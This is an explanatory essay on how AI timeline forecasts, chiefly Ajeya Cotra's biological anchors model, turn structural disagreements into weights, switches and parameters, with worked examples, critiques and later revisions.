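# Anchor weights and switches: how AI timeline models turn disputes about structure into parameters

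## How a dispute about a model's structure becomes a number

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. Some forecasts are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Others are about something narrower, such as the day an AI company no longer needs human programmers. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain and predicted human-level AI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, as the forecasting group AI Futures Project recounts in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Since 2020 forecasters have built more elaborate models, which use equations to turn trends in computing power, spending and AI performance into a probability for each year.

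Modellers disagree about the form of these equations as well as the numbers that go into them. Many handle disagreements about form by adding a parameter. If a critic thinks a curve bends upward, the modeller adds a parameter that controls the bend. If two camps would measure progress differently, the modeller gives each camp's measure a share of the final probability. This is convenient, but it can sometimes mislead readers because it makes a dispute about structure look like any other uncertain number.

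### Values and structures

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, split a statistical model into structural assumptions, which fix how the quantities are related, and parameters, whose meaning depends on the structure. For example, a growth rate for computing power matters a great deal in a model that extrapolates computing power but isn't used in one that extrapolates company revenue. In timeline models, a parameter is any number or setting that a user can change without rewriting the model.

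*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows what a dispute about a value looks like. The forecast concerns the length of task that AI can complete, and it rests on one relation (compute is the field's word for computing power):

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

For the last term, the forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. Someone who expects compute to grow half as fast halves this input and gets half the growth in task length. Two people can disagree about the projections and still use the same equations. Their dispute becomes structural when one of them denies that task length grows in fixed proportion to compute.

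In the best-known timeline model, a 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra replaced the question of when transformative AI will arrive with the narrower question of when a developer could afford enough compute to train it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, partly explained this choice in a 2022 summary: compute has a standard unit, the arithmetic operation, while data and algorithms do not. People who disagree about how fast chips get cheaper can still use Cotra's model. But Epoch AI also listed an objection that no price trend can answer, that compute may not be the main driver of progress.

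A forecaster who accepts that objection has to extrapolate something else, such as revenue or performance on tests. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The choice of which quantity to extrapolate is a structural dispute, and better data on any one of them does not settle it.

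In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND advised officials to understand the models of technological change behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts as data points. They also wanted experts to make clear whether they disagree about facts, theoretical models or moral values. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project went further on how fast AI would improve once it can automate AI research. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he judged that disputes about how to model that period matter more, for now, than evidence about any parameter.

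Other sciences have this problem too. *Model uncertainty*, a groundwater study, compared three models, each based on a rival interpretation of the same geology, to find out how far varying a model's parameters can compensate for an error in its structure.

### Compute, horizons and feedback

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer uses ten times the compute of the base year, and its algorithms need only a quarter as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen forty-fold. The AI Futures Project pointed out in August 2026 that effective compute is undefined until someone picks a measure of capability to determine what counts as the same result.

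An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, the evaluation organisation that introduced the measure, describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measurement also depends on a structural choice, which is the kind of curve to fit. METR (2026) reported that, for recent AI models, reasonable alternatives to the standard curve lower the 50% horizon by up to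 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Research feedback is the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, described it in nearly these words in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If the loop alone makes progress accelerate, without additional compute, forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

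Monte Carlo sampling shows how uncertainty about a model's inputs affects its result. The modeller gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, draws one value from each, runs the model and records the date it produces. After thousands of runs, the modeller uses the share that reach the milestone by 2035 as the probability of arrival by 2035. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses this method. One of its parameters, which measures the returns to software research, ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a draw is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6. Even a wide spread of dates reflects only the forecaster's uncertainty about parameter values, because every run uses the same equations unless the modeller has also made the equations an input.

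### Weights

The simplest way to do that is a mixture: a forecast formed by averaging several probability distributions with weights that sum to one. If T is the date of arrival, P_i is the distribution that option i gives, and w_i is the weight on that option, then

P(T before t) = Σ w_i P_i(T before t)

A forecaster who publishes a mixture claims that one of the options is right and that nobody yet knows which. Each option's weight is the probability that it is the right one. In Cotra's report, the options are anchors, which are reference quantities for how much compute a milestone requires, so an anchor weight is the probability that an anchor is the right guide. Cotra spread 90% of the probability over six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

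Suppose view A spreads the probability of arrival evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031, and view B spreads it evenly from 2045 to 2065. If A gets 40% of the weight, the combined probability reaches 40% at the start of 2031 and stays there for fourteen years. B then adds 3 percentage points a year (60% over twenty years), so the remaining 10 points take three and a third years, and the median falls in 2048. If A gets 60% of the weight, it adds 15 points a year, and the median falls in 2030.

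| Weight on A | Median | Mean | Chance of arrival by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2048.3 | 2044.6 | 40% |
| 49% | 2045.4 | 2042.3 | 49% |
| 51% | 2030.9 | 2041.7 | 51% |
| 60% | 2030.3 | 2039.4 | 60% |

Changing the weight from 49% to 51% moves the median by more than fourteen years, yet few people could say which of those two weights better matches their own belief. The mean is steadier, but in every row it falls between 2031 and 2045, where neither view assigns any probability. The 2048 median is little better, because holders of A think that date impossible and holders of B expect arrival around 2055. If the weights came from averaging across a committee, the headline date may not match any member's view.

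None of this makes the mixture wrong. Someone who is 40% confident in A should have a two-humped forecast, with a fair chance of arrival very soon, then a long gap, then a slow accumulation of probability. The problem is summarizing that forecast with a single date. The last column behaves better, but only because it repeats the weight. Any argument about the chance of arrival by 2040 is therefore an argument about how much to believe A, and the averaging adds nothing to it.

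### Switches

A switch is a setting that turns a mechanism in the model on or off. Suppose a milestone is ten years away at today's pace if research feedback is switched off. With feedback switched on, the pace might rise linearly with progress, reaching three times today's rate at the milestone, and the wait would drop to about five and a half years. If a Monte Carlo run turns the switch on in half its draws, the result is again a mixture, with half the weight on each date.

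A switch makes the user accept all of the modeller's account of a mechanism or none of it. "Off" means that the mechanism contributes nothing, and "on" means that it works as the modeller specified, which in this case raises the pace to three times today's. A critic might believe in the feedback but expect a chip shortage to limit it to a doubling of the pace. That would give about seven years, which neither setting produces. The modeller can accommodate this critic by replacing the switch with a parameter for the strength of the feedback, but the user must then estimate that strength rather than only decide whether the feedback operates.

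### Curves that bend

A nested family is a set of curves or models that become one another as a single parameter varies. Statisticians have long used such families. Draper's example is George Box and George Tiao's 1962 reanalysis of Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights. An earlier analysis had assumed that the errors followed the bell curve. Box and Tiao instead used a family of distributions with one extra parameter. A value of 0 gives the bell curve, 1 gives a sharply peaked distribution with heavier tails, and values approaching −1 give an increasingly flat one.

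In timeline models the usual dispute is whether progress is exponential, with doublings that each take equally long, or superexponential, growing faster than any fixed exponential so that successive doublings take less and less time. One equation can hold both views. Let x be some measure of AI capability, set to 1 today, and let

dx/dt = g·x^(1+ε)

If ε is zero, x grows exponentially at rate g. If ε is negative, x grows more slowly than exponentially. If ε is positive, each gain speeds up the next so strongly that x becomes infinite after a finite time, 1/(εg). Suppose x now doubles at a rate of once a year. After ten years it has grown about 190-fold if ε is −0.1, 1,024-fold if ε is 0, and about 135,000-fold if ε is 0.1.

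If one camp holds that ε is 0 and the other that it is 0.2, the first expects that x will never become infinite, and the second expects that it will in a little over seven years. Setting ε to the midpoint, 0.1, puts the event more than fourteen years away, which is a third hypothesis about the world and perhaps one that neither camp holds. A mixture with equal weights instead gives an even chance of infinity in a little over seven years and an even chance of never. Both procedures look like compromises, but they need different justifications. Choosing 0.1 requires a reason to prefer that value, such as data that favour it over both 0 and 0.2, while an even mixture requires only doubt about which camp is right.

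Forecasters can also combine the devices by spreading probability over the whole range of ε, and the resulting forecast can behave unlike any single curve in the family. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) shows that uncertainty about ε alone can make the expected wait for the explosion infinite, even when ε is known to be positive and every positive value gives a finite date. The wait exceeds t years exactly when ε is smaller than 1/(gt). If values near zero are at all plausible, the chance of so small an ε shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for the average wait to be finite. In the paper's illustration, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten.

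### Differences in substance and shared premises

A reader who finds a weight, a switch or a bend setting in a forecast can ask whether the options behind it differ in substance and what assumptions they share.

For the first of these, Draper's test is whether an alternative structure is plausible on the evidence and leads to substantially different predictions. Two anchors that imply nearly the same date add little, even if the reasoning behind them is very different. However, different dates alone do not show that a model represents a structural dispute. Two camps can agree that the brain sets the requirement but disagree about its computing power enough to put arrival decades apart, in which case they are disputing a value within the same structure.

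A shared premise is an assumption built into every option a model offers, so no setting can remove it. It is harder to see because no setting is named after it, and several models can have the same one. The Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, and Epoch AI's later GATE model both added research feedback, which Cotra's report had left out. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that both also kept the report's method of deriving the compute requirement from the brain. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence for that method. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where visitors can enter their own parameters for Davidson's model and watch the results change. A visitor can raise or lower the compute requirement, but cannot enter the view that no particular amount of effective compute marks the arrival of transformative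 AI.

Forecasters deal with some of these doubts outside the model, by using their judgement to adjust its output into an "all-things-considered" forecast. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model, run with Lifland's parameters, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, the group's milestone for full automation of an AI company's coding work. Lifland's all-things-considered median was mid-2032, mainly to account for undiscovered mistakes and limitations in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model does not represent separately. The same adjustments moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085.

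## Weights over the six biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon transformative AI might arrive. To find out when a developer could afford to train it, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She pictured transformative AI as a single trained system, a "transformative model", running in many copies. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media.

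The report counts arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in numbers so large that only their exponents matter much. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019 used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft. Across Cotra's six anchors, the typical requirement for a transformative model ranges from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

### What each anchor measures

Two of the anchors are based on computation that has already occurred in nature. One of them, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation a human brain performs while growing to adulthood. Cotra assumed the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, which gives 10^24 FLOP over 32 years (about 10^9 seconds). She multiplied this by 1,000, partly because manufactured things tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts, and partly because AI systems already needed much more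 experience than a person gets (AlphaStar had played the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes). The result was a median of 10^27 FLOP, which a later correction raised to 10^28.

The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, that the average one performed 10^4 FLOP a second, about as much as a nematode worm, and that this went on for 10^16 seconds. The total is 10^41 FLOP.

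The other four anchors use a formula for the cost of training a neural network:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. P is the number of adjustable connections in the network. K·P^α is the number of learning episodes the network needs, which grows with its size; Cotra's central estimates were about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. H, the effective horizon length, is how long each episode lasts, or more exactly, how much experience it takes during training to tell whether a small change improved the model.

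Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. That takes a person hours, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. For a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size (F = 10^11, P = 3 × 10^9), the formula gives about 65 billion episodes and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices, which could explain why nobody had done it.

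For a transformative model, Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, and P on 3 × 10^14. She was much less sure of H and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. She divided the range from one second to 32 years into three bands, which she called "somewhat arbitrarily" chosen, and made each band an anchor. The genome anchor keeps F and a horizon of a year or more but reduces P to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might find something similarly compact.

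| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, × 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, episodes of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-level computation, as many connections as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, episodes of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
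| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, episodes of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of the six | Requirement higher than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

Epoch AI's widely read summary swaps the weights on the short and long horizons. The figures here are those in Cotra's report.

### How Cotra set the weights

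Cotra had no data set from which to calculate the weights, and wrote that they depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. She mostly started with the anchors that require the most computation. She estimated a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough, and then an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor's amount or less. She gave 35% to the three anchors that require the least computation and 30% to the medium-horizon anchor, which she thought the most likely. Subtracting these from 80% left 15% for the long-horizon anchor, and the difference between 90% and 80% left 10% for evolution.

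One argument for the 90% was based on AlphaStar, whose whole training run used less computation than the world's animals performed in one second of evolution. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. Cotra based the 80% on her view of the long horizon as a cautious default, in which researchers scale up familiar networks to somewhat more than brain size and find no shortcuts. She could see how someone might say one third instead of 80%. Using one third would shift far more probability than the 15% assigned to the long-horizon anchor itself.

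The choice between horizons depended on what a transformative model has to learn. Cotra argued that it would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Natural selection produced that ability in humans and other animals over generations lasting months or years, so training might need feedback over similar spans. But a model might learn most of what it needs by predicting what comes next, as language models do, with feedback at every word. Researchers might also break long tasks into short steps, or have people reward actions that they expect to have good results later.

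Real training would probably mix short and long episodes, and the average episode length is very sensitive to the proportions. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest episodes, the same fraction of what remains goes to episodes ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, so training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Cotra thought differing intuitions on this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

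For the anchors with low compute requirements, Cotra used a different kind of evidence, which was that nobody had yet built a transformative model. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train, and large companies could have spent far more if they had expected a profit. If 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP were enough, she reasoned, somebody would probably have built such a model already, or at least something with a massive economic impact. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short horizon anchor's, which she took into account when she set their weights. Similar evidence counted against the genome anchor. If the size of the genome determined how much compute learning to learn required, a model that picked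 up video games like a person would have cost little more than $2 million to train, and nobody had produced one.

Cotra counted an anchor as correct if researchers succeeded with any training run in the FLOP range it predicts, whatever the method. The 10% on the genome anchor is therefore roughly the chance that training requires around 3 × 10^33 FLOP, rather than the chance that someone designs a network that works like a genome, which she considered unlikely. The anchors give reasons to take different parts of the FLOP scale seriously, and the mixture is a probability distribution over one unknown number, the FLOP that training requires.

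### From FLOP to dates

Cotra turned this distribution into dates with three trends, whose values Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out:

- Better algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected this to level off after a millionfold improvement.
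- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years. The doublings later slow down until spending hits a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, after which it grows with that economy at about 3% a year.

Multiplying the spending in year t by the FLOP a dollar buys, and by the gain in algorithms since 2020, gives A(t), the largest affordable training run expressed in 2020 FLOP. If R is the requirement, the mixture formula, summed over the anchors, becomes

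P(T before t) = Σ w_i P_i(R < A_i(t))

A has a subscript because algorithms improve at different rates under different anchors. The probability for a single year is how much the sum grows that year.

With Cotra's best guesses, the sum is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reaches 50% in 2052, which she rounded to a median of 2050 to avoid false precision. Strictly, these are probabilities that a developer could afford the training run. Cotra thought they were too high for the near future, when regulation or other obstacles might get in the way, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI. Matthew Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), noted that Cotra, by her own account, had spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the three trends.

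### Moving weight from the long horizon to the short

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, reported that technical reviewers found task length the most contentious part of the analysis. Some of them believed that the most important tasks are among those that take the least compute to train. A reader who agrees can shift weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one, and a simplified version of the model shows roughly how the forecast changes.

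Cotra's forecast can be approximated by giving each anchor a bell curve over the power of ten of its compute requirement. Each curve is centred on Cotra's median with a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of the anchor's probability lies within a factor of 1,000 of the median. The calculation assumes that a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020, that the price of compute halves every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every three. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until 2042, when it reaches 1% of American GDP, or about $400 billion. After that it grows by 3% a year. These assumptions give a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and 52% by 2050, fairly close to Cotra's 8% and 46%.

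| Weight on short / long horizon | Chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough | Chance of arrival by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 25% | 42% | 45% | 2053 |
| 20% / 15% (Cotra) | 50% | 52% | 2049 |
| 30% / 5% | 57% | 60% | 2045 |
| 35% / 0% | 61% | 63% | 2043 |

The second column is easy to check. The short-horizon anchor gives a 91% chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough, and the long-horizon anchor gives a 16% chance. Moving ten points of weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one adds a tenth of the difference, or 7.5 points, to the overall probability.

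Moving the same ten points brings the median forward by about four years, whereas moving only two points in the earlier two-view example shifted it by more than fourteen. The median moves less here because Cotra's anchors overlap and the one with the most weight is in the middle, so the mixture has no long gap for the median to jump across. People can therefore use this forecast without settling whether an anchor should get 15% or 17%.

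The spending trend also affects the result. The largest affordable training run grows tenfold every 2.7 years until 2042, and every 4.3 years after that. With Cotra's weights, the chance of arrival in a given year falls from nearly 3 percentage points in 2040 to under 2 in 2049. The distribution over FLOP is about equally dense at the training runs affordable in those two years, so the ceiling on spending causes nearly all of the fall.

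### The premise under every anchor

The weights determine the model's estimate of how many FLOP it takes to train transformative AI, but they don't change its assumption that transformative AI arrives once someone can pay for a single training run of that size. A user who puts all the weight on the evolution anchor and one who puts it all on the human lifetime anchor will disagree by decades, but both accept this assumption.

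The six anchors are also less varied than their number suggests. The three horizon anchors hold 65% of the weight and differ only in the value of H. The choice among them matters a great deal and reflects real disagreements about learning, but the model represents those disagreements as different values of H. Only the lifetime and evolution anchors, which together hold 15% of the weight, don't use the formula at all.

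In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, one early reader thought the framework could accommodate almost any view. The reader's example was someone who believes that data, not compute, is the bottleneck. That person could move most of the probability towards very high requirements and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection, which would produce whatever dates they believed in. But this would be a different model in Cotra's spreadsheet. The anchors would no longer support its dates, because the size of a brain is not evidence about how quickly companies gather data.

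Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the premise of biological anchors in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did but offered few numbers, though Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* recounts that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that AI advances through new techniques whose requirements nobody can estimate beforehand, so a forecast of what 2020 methods would require is a poor guide to when AI will arrive using methods not yet invented.

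In an example Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky considers AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two or three years, someone in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much compute. But researchers in 2006 were just working out how to train deep networks at all, and Yudkowsky found it absurd that a modest increase in compute would have made up for everything they did not know.

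The example is a more serious objection than a complaint about the rate of progress, which Cotra could answer by entering a faster rate. Her rate is cautious. Epoch AI traces it to a study in which the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms improved 44-fold between 2012 and 2018, a halving time of little more than a year. But that study measured the fall in the compute needed for something researchers already knew how to do. It is unclear whether old methods could do a task that nobody can yet do, even with unlimited compute, so "the requirement at 2020 algorithms" may not be a definite number. If it isn't, the six anchors have nothing to estimate, and changing their weights doesn't help.

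Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, answered within the month. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) argues that most of the critique is aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make, about how developers will build transformative AI and about how compute estimates relate to a forecaster's overall view. He gave a fuller defence, written for sceptics in general, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. There he conceded that anyone was unlikely to create transformative AI through one giant run of trial and error, that compute was probably not the only major obstacle, and that AI could easily arrive much earlier or later for reasons the model leaves out. The reviewer of Cotra's draft had likened it to a climate model, but Karnofsky contrasted the two because a climate model tries to include every major factor and settle on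 a best guess, and Cotra's model does not.

What the method could do, he argued, was limit the range of reasonable opinion. He gave three judgements based largely on it:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

He argued for 2060 on the grounds that developers would by then be "swimming in compute", able to afford roughly the largest runs one could imagine needing, and would have had forty years to solve the other problems. The simplified model above gives a similar date for the compute, with the affordable run reaching 10^38 FLOP, the long-horizon median, in about 2061.

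This is a good answer to someone who thinks AI is centuries away. If even a wasteful method becomes affordable by 2060, a sceptic has to explain why nobody will make it work or find a better one. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, who thought AI would come sooner, because someone could find a more efficient method before the wasteful one becomes affordable. Karnofsky did resist putting more than 50% on AI by 2036, but he relied partly on judgement from outside the model, including that he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm within fifteen years. The forecast was criticised for being too late. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), praised much of the report but wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

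The reply also implies that the exact weights matter mainly for estimating a median, which on Karnofsky's reading is the least trustworthy part of the output. Someone who argues that AI is likely by 2060 because developers can afford even the long-horizon training run needs a view about the expensive anchors, but hardly any view about how to divide the remaining weight.

### What the remaining 10% covers

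Cotra defined the last 10% as the probability that a transformative model would need more computation than the evolution anchor implies, given 2020 algorithms. It does not cover broader doubts about the framework. She had no way to estimate how much more computation would be needed, so she assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. The model's probability of transformative AI this century therefore cannot exceed 90%, whatever happens to prices and spending.

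Cotra assumes in her definition that developers have the training data and simulated environments they need, so the 10% does not cover a shortage of data. Nor does it cover regulation, war or a collapse in investment. It covers only the possibility that the anchors are too low. If a new technique makes transformative AI need far less computation than the anchors imply, as Yudkowsky expected, the model can account for it only through the low tail of the anchors and the trend in algorithms.

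*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether the evolution anchor is an upper limit on the computation needed. Some readers have treated it as one because they assume that computation equal to all of evolution must be enough. Cotra's figure of 10^41 includes only the computation done by animal brains, not what it would take to simulate their environment. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would have to simulate some of that environment, which might take more computation than the brains. Cotra thought the brains would likely account for most of the computation, though she called this less clear than some of her other assumptions.

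She was willing to accept a reserve of about 25%, but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more. In the simplified model, raising the reserve to 25% and shrinking the six anchors in proportion moves the median from 2049 to 2055. It also lowers the model's maximum probability for this century to 75%.

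## The biological anchors model with other people's inputs and later data

Cotra made her spreadsheet public, so anyone who disagreed with a value could enter another and see the resulting date. Several forecasters did, and Cotra revised the model herself in 2022. By 2026 there was enough data to check some of her original values.

### Superforecasters' trends with Cotra's anchors

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast catastrophic risks and argued over them in teams. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and the rest were experts of various kinds. A few questions were about quantities in Cotra's model. Rose Hadshar and the institute entered the superforecasters' median answers to these questions into a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet.

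| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| That cost doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

No question in the tournament asked how many FLOP a transformative model would need, so Hadshar and the institute kept Cotra's six anchors and her weights and changed only the trends.

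| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The median moved by forty years with the weights unchanged. Spending growth made the largest difference. The superforecasters' answers imply that the largest training run of 2050 will cost about $300 million, while spending in the simplified version of Cotra's model used above reaches about $450 billion by then.

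Many of the forecasters reached their spending figures by multiplying current costs by a modest factor. Cotra instead assumed that a company would have the prospect of building a transformative model, and estimated how much it could raise to do so. Someone who doubts that such a model is possible will also doubt that anyone will spend $100 billion on training one. Their spending forecast therefore already includes some of their scepticism about the requirement, which they were not asked about.

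The questions also differed from the model's inputs in other ways. The hardware question covered retail prices, though Cotra thought large companies pay two to three times less. The algorithms question covered only image recognition, and only up to 2030. Some answers were also poor. According to one team's notes, which Hadshar quotes, five of its eight forecasters had used faulty price data. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had already shown that the superforecasters' 2024 figures for hardware prices and training costs were wrong.

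The 2090 forecast is hard to attribute to anyone. Cotra would reject the spending trend, and Hadshar and the institute thought the forecasters were unlikely to accept the model's assumptions, including its compute requirement.

### What the same forecasters said about AGI

After the tournament, the institute asked participants directly about advanced AI. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world equally profoundly. It defined transformative AI by economic growth. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compared the answers with the model's output and with answers to an earlier tournament question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

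| Event | Superforecasters |
|---|---|
| Training run affordable by 2070 (Cotra's model, their trends) | 35% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (world output grows more than 15% in a year) | 3.75% |
| Growth of more than 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% |

The gap between 35% and 3.75% does not come from a stricter definition of transformative AI. Cotra said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that she meant AI that makes growth ten times faster, doubling the economy every two and a half years. That is about 32% a year, more than twice the survey's threshold. The survey did require the growth to have happened, while the model only estimates whether someone could pay for the training. But a few years' delay between the two would not explain a ninefold difference.

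One explanation is that the forecasters rejected the model's premise. If they believed their own trends, 3.75% would mean roughly a one-in-nine chance that affordable compute leads to transformative AI by 2070. That opinion is coherent, and some of the arguments they wrote during the tournament support it. They thought that AI might need new breakthroughs, that training data might run out, and that the last part of the problem might be very hard.

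Cotra's model has no good way to express the opinion that the field is waiting for an idea. A user could come closest by raising the 10% probability reserved for requirements above the evolution anchor to about 90% and shrinking the six anchors' weights in proportion. This would reproduce the 3.75%, but it would also imply that training probably takes more computation than the evolution anchor, which someone with this opinion need not believe.

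The other explanation is that the forecasters were inconsistent, and there is plenty of evidence for this too. Their median probability of very fast growth was lower for 2100 than for 2070. Seventy-eight superforecasters answered each question, and if they were the same people, some of them must have contradicted themselves to produce those medians. About 26% put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. They also thought Bostrom was more likely to affirm by 2050 that AGI exists than AGI was to exist by 2070. Bostrom's standard for AGI might be lower than the survey's, but it would have to be much lower to explain this.

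Both explanations are probably partly right. When wording alone shifts the answers this much, 3.75% is a poor measure of what the forecasters believed, and the ninefold gap overstates how firmly they rejected the model. A conditional question, such as how likely transformative AI would be within ten years of a developer being able to afford 10^36 FLOP, would have shown whether they disputed Cotra's premise or just her trends.

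### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* lists her reasons roughly in order of importance. She did not give the number of years each reason contributed to the ten-year shift, but the simplified model gives a rough idea for some of them.

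| Change | What it altered | Effect on the median in the simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough to count as transformative | Definition of the target | Works through the next two rows |
| The first such models need not learn new skills efficiently | Weights, towards shorter horizons | 4 years earlier for every ten points moved from the long horizon to the short |
| Scaling up language models might be enough | A new anchor and its weight | 5 years earlier if it takes ten points from the long horizon |
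| Spending and research effort rise as AI becomes useful | Trends | Not estimated |
| Compute in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than assumed | Starting value | 4 years earlier |

The new anchor, which Cotra called GPT-N, describes a brain-sized network that gets feedback about once per second of experience during training, as a language model does. The old short-horizon anchor averaged about 32 seconds of experience between feedback, so the new one needs about a thirtieth of the compute. Cotra's explanation gave it "significant weight" but no figure, and the ten points in the table are only an illustration. Those ten points and the cheaper compute together bring the simplified model's median to 2041. This is close to her new date, although she also had other reasons for moving it, some of which pointed towards later dates.

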